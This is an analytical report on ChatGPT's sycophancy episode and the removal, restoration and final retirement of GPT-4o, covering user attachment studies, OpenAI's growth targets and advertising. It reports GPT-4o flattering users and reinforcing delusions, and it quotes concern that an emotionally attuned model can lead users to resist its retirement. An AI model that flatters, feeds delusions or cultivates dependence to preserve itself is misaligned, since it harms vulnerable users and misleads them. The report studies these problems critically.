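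Testers also judged praise of themselves, whereas readers of screenshots judged praise of somebody else. Interconnects argues that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, and calls the choice of rater "important and understudied". Praise also loses its value once people know that everyone gets it. The author Tim Urban gave some chapters of a manuscript to what he called "Sycophantic GPT" and reported, "now I feel like Mark Twain". He had seen the other screenshots and could laugh at the compliment, but a tester who received it in private had less reason to laugh. This explanation is convincing, but the evidence for it is anecdotal.

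The journalist Kelsey Piper compared HH to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original Coca-Cola in taste tests but met a public backlash. She wrote that flattering answers probably win a side-by-side comparison, but "when the flattery is ubiquitous, it's too much and users hate it". OpenAI's admission that it had neglected changes in use over time is consistent with her explanation.

Experiments give Piper's theory only mixed support. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbot became less appealing over a month, but Ibrahim and colleagues' agreeable one did not over three weeks. The timing also fits the theory poorly, because users turned against HH within a weekend. If employees are right that HH raised daily return in the A/B test, testers kept coming back even after repeated use. Users may have already been losing patience after four weeks of GG, but the testers had used GG too. Repeated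 exposure probably contributed to the revolt, but the difference between a random sample of users and the people who post about ChatGPT explains it better.

OpenAI monitored HH's usage and ratings for two days before withdrawing it, so it could narrow this down, but it has not said what the data showed. If people were using ChatGPT less or rating it worse, the mistake had shown up in the company's ordinary measures, though later than it should have, and OpenAI lost nothing by withdrawing HH. If the numbers still looked good on Sunday, OpenAI withdrew a version that was succeeding by those measures because the public was mocking it.

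## The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 and its return

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed eight older models from ChatGPT. They included GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Complaints led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back that month. Earlier complaints had led it to withdraw one version of the model in April.

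OpenAI gave no notice period. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5. Conversations started with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5, and those started with o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, reopened in GPT-5 Thinking. Developers who paid for OpenAI's API kept access to the older models.

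GPT-5 was a group of models. A router, which Altman called the autoswitcher, examined each message and sent it either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons first. Altman had described the old menu of models as a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). He had a point, because many people had never changed the default model and so had never tried a reasoning model. Within days of the launch, the share of users who used one rose from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the $20 Plus plan, according to figures from Altman reported by VentureBeat. But the router also let OpenAI decide how much computing to use for each answer. Users couldn't see which model had replied, and some suspected that they were getting the cheaper one.

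### How OpenAI gave way

On Friday Altman took questions about GPT-5 on Reddit, and complaints about the loss of GPT-4o filled the thread. Shortly before noon Pacific time, he replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He wrote that OpenAI would bring the model back for Plus users and "watch usage to determine how long to support it".

At first subscribers had to turn on older models in their settings. On Tuesday 12 August OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it. A separate setting restored o3 and GPT-4.1. Only subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan got GPT-4.5. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman gave the reason, "it costs a lot of GPUs" (the chips that run the models). Free users got none of the older models back.

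Turley said that not keeping GPT-4o, at least for a time, was "a miss", and that the "level of attachment" had surprised him (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). Two days later, at dinner with Turley and a group of reporters, Altman said that OpenAI had "screwed some things up", according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, which calls the episode the largest user backlash in the company's history. OpenAI had assumed that nearly everyone would be glad of a better model. Altman himself had decided to restore GPT-4o, according to a Verge report carried by OODA Loop.

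### Five different complaints

The faulty router was the easiest problem to fix. Altman wrote on Friday that it had been broken for much of launch day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (Willison). People who compared the two models on Thursday were therefore partly testing a broken product, and may have blamed the new model for worse answers that the router caused.

Usage limits were also simple to change. Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that subscribers wanted back the unlimited use they had with some older models. OpenAI doubled the GPT-5 limits for Plus users, then raised the allowance for GPT-5 Thinking to 3,000 messages a week. It could make these changes and repair the router without bringing back GPT-4o.

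Other people had built their work around GPT-4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes someone who had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a complaint from a writer who had relied on GPT-4o for sharp critiques of fiction and found that GPT-5 discussed a story it had plainly not read. A few months' notice would have helped these people adapt.

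Advance notice would have helped users less if their objection was to losing the ability to choose a model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user in Lai's study wrote. "That's a basic right that you took away."

Some people had lost a companion. One Reddit user, quoted in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025), wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning." Another user, who had named the chatbot Rui, insisted, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A smarter model didn't help these users, because they wanted GPT-4o's personality and GPT-5 had a different one.

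### What the #Keep4o posts contain

Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and three researchers have tried to measure their reasons. Lai collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, dated 6 to 14 August. Two people checked every post against ten categories and agreed closely. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the categories, but about two thirds of the 611 that fitted at least one expressed attachment.

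Lai also tested whether the way OpenAI removed the model had made people angrier, using word lists to score how strongly each post described a loss of choice and whether it demanded rights or a say in decisions. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) made such demands, compared with about 15% of all the others, including those that described losing choice in milder terms. Coercive language had no such link with expressions of grief. This fits the idea that an imposed change turns private disappointment into a political complaint, but 31 posts is a small sample, and someone who writes that a company forced a change on them is already close to making a demand about rights.

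*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared Japanese and English posts. The sample was 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90% of them from X, found by searching for hashtags and terms such as "4o". Naito and a GPT-5 model coded the posts separately, and Naito settled disagreements. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to a Japanese tendency to define oneself through relationships, but the study didn't test this. The coding rules assigned ambiguous posts to the more emotional category, which probably raised both figures.

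Wu's sample is far larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, so it covers the model's final retirement as well as its first removal. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller related model, to classify the posts. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The most common reason was trust or a continuing relationship (37% of those posts), followed by the model's style and the quality of its answers (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equivalent (28%). Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. One person and five language models have rechecked the reasons in 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, but Wu has not finished checking the other categories.

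| Study | Posts analysed | Coder | Share expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 in English | Two people | 27% |
| Naito | 76 in English, 74 in Japanese | One person and a language model | 38% English, 78% Japanese |
| Wu | 57,419 in many languages | A language model | 15% gave it as a reason |

The shares differ largely because the studies counted different things. Wu counted only posts that used the relationship as an argument for keeping the model, so a post saying only that its writer missed the model might not be counted. All three studies found that attachment was common among the protesters and that many had other grievances. None can show how common attachment was among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, because people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

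### Attachment before the April update

The attachment had been growing for more than a year, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that can pick out recurring topics in text without being given them in advance, and a language model to label every post. It then looked for the dates when each topic began to grow faster or slower.

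Posts about companionship or attachment made up 0.6% of the forum in January 2023 and 3.8% at their peak in April 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% to 3.0% by November 2025. Both shares began to climb when GPT-4o launched on 13 May 2024. HH appeared almost a year later, so it can't have started the trend, but it and the publicity about it may have contributed to the April peak.

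The dating is less exact than it looks because Dai and colleagues allowed a trend to change only on the dates of twelve major releases. Their method would therefore date any rise in the spring of 2024 to a nearby launch. OpenAI had also introduced a memory feature that April, and the researchers make no formal claim about cause. A topic's share of posts also reflects what people think is worth discussing, which can change even if they use the chatbot in the same way.

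The study separates people who used ChatGPT for therapy from those who used it for companionship, two groups that the public argument often combined. Of the 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 concerned both. Among posts about therapy alone, 20% described ChatGPT improving the person's life and 1% complained of a recent decline in quality. Among posts about companionship alone, the figures were 4.9% and 6.6%. People who treated ChatGPT as a companion were therefore much more likely to notice, or at least to report, that the model had changed.

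In launch week the forum received 4,898 posts, roughly five times its usual volume. Of these, 1,332 expressed frustration with the new version, objected to the loss of GPT-4o and of control, or reported missing conversations. At least 406 of these complaints, or 30.5%, involved emotional engagement. Dai and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's finding that only about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional matters. A share of Reddit complaints is not directly comparable to a share of ChatGPT messages, but together the figures explain how OpenAI could underestimate the reaction, since a use that accounts for few messages can still matter a great deal to the people who use ChatGPT that way.

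OpenAI had warnings. Its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o included a section on emotional reliance, and Altman wrote after the GPT-5 launch that the company had been "closely tracking" attachment "for the past year or so". Dai and colleagues calculate that an automatic monitor of the forum would have flagged the growth in therapy posts by 29 October 2024, although they chose which topic to watch in hindsight. OpenAI seems to have missed that people were attached to one model more than to the product. Return rates for ChatGPT could not have revealed this while GPT-4o was the default, because they did not distinguish people who came back for the model from those who came back for the product. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that strange things were happening "on a scale I didn't appreciate before the attempted deprecation of the model" (Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

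### Subscriptions and the promise to watch usage

OpenAI restored GPT-4o about a day after removing it, and only for paying customers. Several people in the Reddit thread said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and Ticong's headline refers to cancellations. But Ticong gives no number, and there appear to be no published figures on how many people left. There is also no public record of OpenAI's own subscription data from the time of Altman's decision.

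OpenAI could probably absorb the direct loss of revenue from cancellations. For every 100,000 people who cancelled a $20-a-month plan, it would lose $24 million a year, about a quarter of 1% of the nearly $10 billion it expected from ChatGPT in 2025. Altman told reporters that revenue from the programming interface had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch, but that money came from developers, who had never lost GPT-4o, so the increase isn't evidence of how subscribers reacted. The company may have worried more about its reputation, or about losing momentum while it was raising money, but no one at OpenAI has said so on the record.

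The #Keep4o posts offer weak evidence that most protesters stayed. Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's sample were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's chatbot, and Lai also found few stories of leaving. People who left had less reason to keep posting, so the posts may understate departures. Lai suggests that many felt they couldn't leave because they believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o and only OpenAI could provide it. If so, these customers were unusually unlikely to leave as long as OpenAI kept the model available, and they had a strong reason to pay.

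OpenAI limited GPT-4o to subscribers, so free users who had lost a companion had to pay $20 a month to get it back. The limit also had a practical justification, since Altman warned that week of a "severe capacity challenge" and running GPT-4o for everyone alongside GPT-5 would have tied up many chips. A chip shortage and a wish to sell subscriptions would both have led to this policy, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

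Altman's promise to watch usage is clearer evidence of how OpenAI was thinking. A few days after the launch, he published a long post on X that he described as his current thinking, not yet company policy. He wrote that he would be proud if people got good advice and became more satisfied with their lives over the years, even if they relied on ChatGPT a lot. He thought it would be bad if they felt better after talking but were drifting away from their longer-term wellbeing, or if they wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to. The distinction is sensible, but neither a count of GPT-4o's users nor a return rate can separate the good kind of reliance from the bad. Protesters also knew that usage would decide the model's future, which gave them a reason to use it more.

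### Adult choice and a model with known faults

In the same post, Altman wrote that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play but "a small percentage cannot", and that OpenAI did not want its models to reinforce the delusions of someone in a "mentally fragile state". He also said the company would generally "treat adult users like adults", which would sometimes mean pushing back to make sure they were getting what they really wanted. At the dinner he said "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT, though 1% would have been 7 million people.

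People who wanted the model back could point to ways it had helped users. One Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes credited GPT-4o with helping its author through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life", according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Platformer argued that AI companies should give users at least several months' warning before removing a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm, and should leave them as much control as possible. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, said a chatbot ought to be more careful with questions such as whether to leave a partner, but that losing it without warning could be painful for someone who already depends on it for such advice. None of the studies of the protest measured anyone's health before and after the removal, so it is unknown how much harm the removal did.

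On 4 August, three days before the launch, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Yet by the end of the next week it was offering the model to all subscribers. The Decoder reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o, and that lawyers for victims accuse OpenAI of putting engagement before safety. According to Platformer, The Wall Street Journal examined 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them.

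The case count is weaker evidence than it sounds. GPT-4o was the default model for 15 months, so most cases from that time would involve it even if it were no worse than its rivals. The test by Kirgis and colleagues, in which GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, is better evidence. A person prone to delusions was probably safer with the new model.

OpenAI may not have removed GPT-4o to protect users. The Decoder links the August removal to reports of harm, but Altman justified it at the time mainly as a way to simplify a confusing menu and give people a better model. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-4o to developers throughout, which it would hardly have done if it considered the model too dangerous to offer. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI reversed a product decision rather than abandoning a safety decision under commercial pressure, and it did so despite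 the known safety problem.

The argument that adults should be free to choose their model is least convincing for the people critics worried about most, because someone who believes that GPT-4o has revealed a hidden truth will choose it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to resist its retirement. Roon found it "hair raising" that many of the private messages asking for GPT-4o's return were "clearly written by 4o", though another user replied that people had written them. But a company could use this reasoning to dismiss any customer who likes a product, and many of the protesters wanted GPT-4o for ordinary work.

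Naito and Platformer proposed similar remedies for opposite worries. Naito feared that attachment would keep models with known faults in service too long, and recommended a gradual launch with a short period in which both models are available. Platformer feared sudden loss and wanted months of notice. A fixed closing date would have given people time to adjust and limited how long vulnerable users had access to the older model. Altman told reporters that future retirements would have a clearer "transition period" (*Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5*). But OpenAI set no closing date for GPT-4o that August, and made its future depend on how many subscribers kept using it.

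## Growth targets, a warmer GPT-5 and the final retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI brought back GPT-4o only for paying customers. Everyone else still had GPT-5, which some of them found cold. On 15 August 2025, eight days after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI announced on X that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier". It wrote that users would notice "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery", and that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality. A developer copied the announcement into OpenAI's forum under the title *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*.

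Futurism objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising what users type differs from sycophancy. One answer is that "good question" is informative only if the chatbot doesn't also write it in reply to bad questions. Otherwise it is mild flattery. The developer on the forum was already complaining that "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers where it hadn't before.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy in April, so being able to report that tests found no rise was some progress. But the company published neither the prompts nor the results, and finding no rise is weak evidence if the test was small. If GPT-5 flattered people 20% of the time and OpenAI tried 500 prompts on each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 percentage points, so a real increase to 23% could easily be mistaken for chance.

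### Rerouted conversations

In autumn 2025, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages, such as those from people in distress, to models it considered safer, even if a subscriber had switched back to GPT-4o. One person who thought of ChatGPT as something like a friend, "the Hobbes to my Calvin", complained that this routing "too often got in the way". The complaint was a comment on *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, a November 2025 post by Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications.

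In late October Altman took questions on a livestream, and those about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Many came from users who feared they would lose their favourite chatbot because of the new mental health guardrails, according to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. Altman said the model was harming some users but promised paying adults would keep it, at least for now.

The routing is hard to explain as a way to increase use, since it annoyed some of OpenAI's most devoted paying customers. A family had sued the company in August over their son's suicide, so OpenAI had a legal reason to act as well as an ethical one. Either way, it was willing to make a popular model less appealing in the conversations where the model could do the most harm.

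### Code Orange

In October Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", he wrote, and the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned this from four employees with access to OpenAI's internal Slack.

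The number of daily users depends on how many people use ChatGPT at all and how often they open it:

daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week / 7

OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the time. If they opened ChatGPT on three days a week on average, it had about 343 million daily users. To raise that by 5%, OpenAI could attract another 40 million weekly users with the same habits. Or it could raise the average from 3 days to 3.15, or about one extra day every seven weeks for each existing user. A more likeable personality could plausibly produce a change that small without an advertising campaign.

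Code Orange is the clearest reported link between a growth target and ChatGPT's personality. The head of the product told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, and in the same message pointed them to a target for daily use. But the reporters don't quote any instruction to make ChatGPT more flattering or to weaken its safeguards. "Connecting" may have referred to a stiff tone, needless refusals or lecturing, all fair complaints about a chatbot. OpenAI had begun to make GPT-5 warmer two months earlier, so Code Orange can't have started that work, but it did add a numerical target and a deadline.

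Altman was also relaxing restrictions that month. In mid-October he wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published estimates of psychosis and mania, but they don't isolate ChatGPT's effect, so they can't be used to confirm or refute his claim.

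### A choice of tones

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November and said it had designed the update to make ChatGPT "more enjoyable to talk to", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). Besides the default, users could now choose a professional, friendly, candid, quirky, efficient, cynical or nerdy tone. After OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, they could also adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was.

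Simo explained that some people want short, neutral answers from a chatbot and others want empathy, so a single personality would always disappoint somebody. She said the model has the same capabilities in every tone. She also wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, but that this would clearly be a bad idea. She said one of the central questions her colleagues debated was where to draw that line.

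Letting users choose a tone has two advantages over a flattering default. The friendly tone reaches only people who select it, whereas HH reached everyone, including people who didn't know OpenAI had changed the model. People who select the tone also know that the friendliness is a setting, so they may be less inclined to take a compliment on their business plan as a judgement of its merits. The choice also lets OpenAI please people who miss GPT-4o without imposing that style on people who found it unbearable.

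But choosing a tone doesn't settle how often ChatGPT should agree with users, since it can correct them or wrongly agree with them in any tone. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement was about as persuasive in a machine-like style as in a warm one, which suggests that tone and agreement are separate problems. OpenAI could therefore offer eight tones and have the same sycophancy problem in all of them. It would need to measure agreement in each, and Simo's post includes no such results.

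The settings have the same weakness as the choice of models in August, because they rely on the judgement of the people most at risk from flattery. The default still matters most, since few people change their settings. OpenAI also made the default more conversational in GPT-5.1, so people who never opened the settings still got a warmer chatbot.

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it wrote that feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro subscribers who preferred the old model's style and warmth had "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2". This public statement is firmer evidence than any leaked memo that users' preferences changed ChatGPT's personality after the rollback. Some of the company's most attached paying customers thus influenced a product that hundreds of millions of other people used for free.

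### Code red

On Monday 1 December 2025 Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier to wide praise, and Altman wanted employees to focus on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. He postponed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday citing the Wall Street Journal.

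OpenAI's executives played down the alarm. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called the code red a common way for a company to force itself to focus (Nolan's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, 2025). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI had declared code reds before (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Both had an interest in sounding calm, but the label alone shows little about how worried the company was.

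In the memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", according to Journal passages quoted in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Tangermann concludes that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if that made its models more sycophantic. This is an inference, since nothing he quotes from the memo mentions sycophancy. "Better" use could also mean correcting ratings for their known bias towards flattery.

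There are still good reasons for concern. OpenAI listed better use of user feedback among the changes that may have made GPT-4o sycophantic in its account of the April failure. Seven months after that account was published, the company's chief executive asked for almost the same thing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that voters on LM Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, favoured the more agreeable of two answers. A company that wants to lead the site's ranking therefore has a reason to make its model agreeable, and the ranking won't show whether the model has become too agreeable.

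No published test isolates code red's effect on ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out less than two weeks after the memo, which left little time to retrain a model in response. Any effect on personality would more likely appear in later versions.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5. It justified the decision by saying that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative support GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

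OpenAI didn't say how many people that percentage represents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, assumed 100 million daily users and arrived at 100,000 people. That is probably too low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the daily audience in the hundreds of millions as early as spring 2025. The total would be 200,000 with 200 million daily users, or 800,000 if OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 800 million weekly users. The Journal's estimate of hundreds of thousands fits that range.

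Even an accurate count of daily users would understate how many people wanted GPT-4o, because most users had no access to it. It was available only to people paying at least $20 a month. If they made up 5% of users, then 0.1% of all users was 2% of those with access. Subscribers also had to select GPT-4o from a submenu for each new chat, and the low use of reasoning models before GPT-5 had shown that menus put people off. A daily figure also undercounts occasional users, since someone who talked to GPT-4o only on Sundays would be counted one day in seven.

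Altman's promise to watch usage may have raised the figure by giving supporters a reason to use the model more. Even so, 2% of eligible customers is a small minority. OpenAI was right that few people used GPT-4o by then, but it had helped reduce usage by limiting the model to subscribers and placing it in a submenu. Similarly, when GPT-4o was the default, its high usage had counted in its favour.

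The announcement doesn't mention harm. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials said in internal meetings they were removing GPT-4o partly because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer models (To Vima). This fits Altman's remarks in October and the safety routing. OpenAI also had a reason not to say so publicly. A California judge was about to combine 13 lawsuits against the company over suicides, breakdowns and a killing, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could have used an admission that GPT-4o was hard to make safe.

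The commercial cost of removing the model was modest. If between 200,000 and 800,000 people had all cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would have lost $48 million to $192 million a year, or roughly 0.5% to 2% of the revenue it had expected from ChatGPT in 2025. Most would probably have stayed, and OpenAI could use the chips that had run GPT-4o for something else. By then, retiring the model largely served both safety and revenue, so it isn't a clear case of OpenAI putting safety ahead of revenue.

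### Two weeks' notice

In August, Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice, less than it gave users of some other models.

| Model removed from ChatGPT | Announced | Removed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (first removal) | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 (original version) | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 3 months |
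| GPT-4o (final removal) | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 29 days |

OpenAI gave the same 15 days' notice for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, so it didn't single out GPT-4o. A short notice period would also make sense if the company thought the model was dangerous, but the announcement didn't say so. Two weeks was little time for the people most attached to GPT-4o to prepare.

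Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, cried when he heard the news. He told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night the previous April, and he called removing it "evil". Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said a persona she calls Jayce had made her more confident, and she feared that losing GPT-4o could lead some users to kill themselves. Others thought it cruel to remove the model the day before Valentine's Day. More than 20,000 people signed over half a dozen petitions, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". When Altman appeared on the TBPN podcast a week before the removal, a host told him that thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat.

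Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor who sits on OpenAI's wellbeing council, thought the model had kept many people "glued to it" in a way that could be harmful. Her view is compatible with Estrella's, because a chatbot that is always available and always on the user's side may help one person through a terrible night and encourage another person's delusion. One user's gratitude isn't enough to tell which effect is more common.

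This time OpenAI did not give way, probably in part because the protest came from a much smaller group. Free users had lost GPT-4o six months earlier, and subscribers who only wanted a warmer tone could now select one.

Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and OpenAI continued to sell it to developers through the API. OpenAI promised developers advance notice of any retirement in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, a help page that still described the model as available through the API in June 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* up to the end of October announce no change, though the company would normally announce an API retirement elsewhere.

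Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users who tried to rebuild their companions through the API. These replacements may have been riskier than what they lost, since Kirgis and colleagues had found that GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in ChatGPT. As in August, OpenAI's continued sale of the model to developers also weakens the safety explanation for removing it from ChatGPT, unless the company was mainly concerned with how many vulnerable people could reach it easily.

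### Advertising arrives

Altman postponed advertising only briefly. OpenAI announced its plans for ads on 16 January 2026, less than seven weeks after the code red memo, and began testing them in the United States on 9 February. It extended the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand after 26 March, according to the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC. Altman had once called ads a "last resort" and the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*.

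OpenAI set out five principles for advertising in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The first four are that ads should support its mission, ads should not affect ChatGPT's answers, conversations should stay private from advertisers, and users should control their data. Under the fifth, "long-term value", OpenAI promised not to optimise for time spent and to put trust and user experience ahead of revenue. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI also said it wouldn't show ads to people it believed were under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics.

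That last restriction matters for sycophancy. If OpenAI enforces it, the company earns no ad revenue from a long conversation about someone's despair and has no direct advertising reason to prolong it. It still has an indirect reason, because a person who confides in ChatGPT every night is also likely to ask it for recipes, where ads can appear. OpenAI's own example of an ad was for hot sauce under a list of Mexican dishes.

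How OpenAI charges for ads affects what it gains from more use. By late March some buyers could pay as little as $15 per thousand views, a quarter of the launch price. At that rate a free user would have to see about 1,300 ads in a month to bring in as much as one $20 subscription. Advertisers can now also pay only when someone clicks. The Next Web notes that this ties OpenAI's revenue to user engagement, but under this pricing more answers would earn nothing unless someone clicked an ad. OpenAI therefore gains most when people turn to ChatGPT just before they buy something, which rewards frequent visits and trust in ChatGPT's recommendations more than long conversations. OpenAI could literally keep its promise about time spent and still pursue the Code Orange memo's goal for daily users.

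Zoë Hitzig, an economist by training, made a similar point when she resigned from OpenAI on the Monday the test began (SiliconANGLE, 2026). She had spent two years there working on how the company built and priced its models and on early safety policies. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. Hitzig doesn't think ads are immoral, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. But she feared that later ones wouldn't, because the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". She wrote that Facebook had promised its users control over their data and votes on policy, then gradually dropped those commitments as it came to depend on advertising.

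She also wrote that OpenAI already optimises for daily active users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic". Although she had worked at OpenAI, she presented the claim about daily users as something others had reported, and "likely" marks the part about flattery as her own inference. The essay therefore offers an informed judgement about incentives, but no new evidence about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o.

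She suggests that businesses that use AI to replace paid work could pay a surcharge to fund free access for everyone else. If OpenAI does run ads, an independent board that includes users' representatives could have binding authority over how it uses their conversations. Or a cooperative with a legal duty to its members could hold the data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does with health records. The surcharge would do the most to reduce flattery, because OpenAI would depend less on free users for income. The other two proposals would restrict what OpenAI can do with conversations but would not reduce its incentive to seek more of them.

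### Missed goals and newer models

In April 2026 the Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and several monthly sales targets in 2026. OpenAI also still had trouble keeping subscribers, according to Bloomberg's summary, *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). To go from 800 million to a billion, OpenAI would have needed 25% more weekly users in the last months of the year, while the goal in the Code Orange memo was only 5% more daily users. The smaller goal may mean managers had already lowered their expectations by October, although daily and weekly users can grow at different rates. Nobody has reported whether OpenAI met the 5% goal.

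The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI missed its targets because ChatGPT had become less flattering. Google had a strong new model, and the Journal linked the missed sales to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses, who have less use for a warm chatbot. OpenAI reportedly responded by shifting its attention from the consumer market towards coding tools and corporate customers (CTech's *Code red*). That shift makes ChatGPT's warmth matter less to OpenAI's income, but OpenAI also missed a target for weekly users and lost subscribers, which makes it more important that users keep coming back.

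ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 6 August 2026, when OpenAI published *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The company wrote that the updated model gives more focused answers and "offers a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". On OpenAI's test of financial, medical and legal questions, answers with a factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant, but the company gave no figure for how often the model simply agrees with users. It also trained the model not to present itself to under-18s as a substitute for real relationships.

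OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT's main chat on 7 October. Its release notes describe answers that mix text with diagrams and calculators, and a model that can start replying while it is still thinking. They list no change to its personality. In July, the company had given paying users more room to describe the personality they wanted by raising the limit on custom instructions from 1,500 to 5,000 characters.

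Another new feature may make return rates harder to interpret. In late September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, and a month later it began testing dots that can text their users first. Someone who opens ChatGPT because of such a text counts as a returning user, even if they would not have come back on their own.

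## Tests, rules and lawsuits aimed at flattery since the rollback

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to test its models for flattery and make other changes to how it approves them. It had begun the tests more than a year before dots started texting people. Since the promise, families and state governments have sued the company, and many of them argue that it still puts engagement ahead of safety.

### The promises of May 2025

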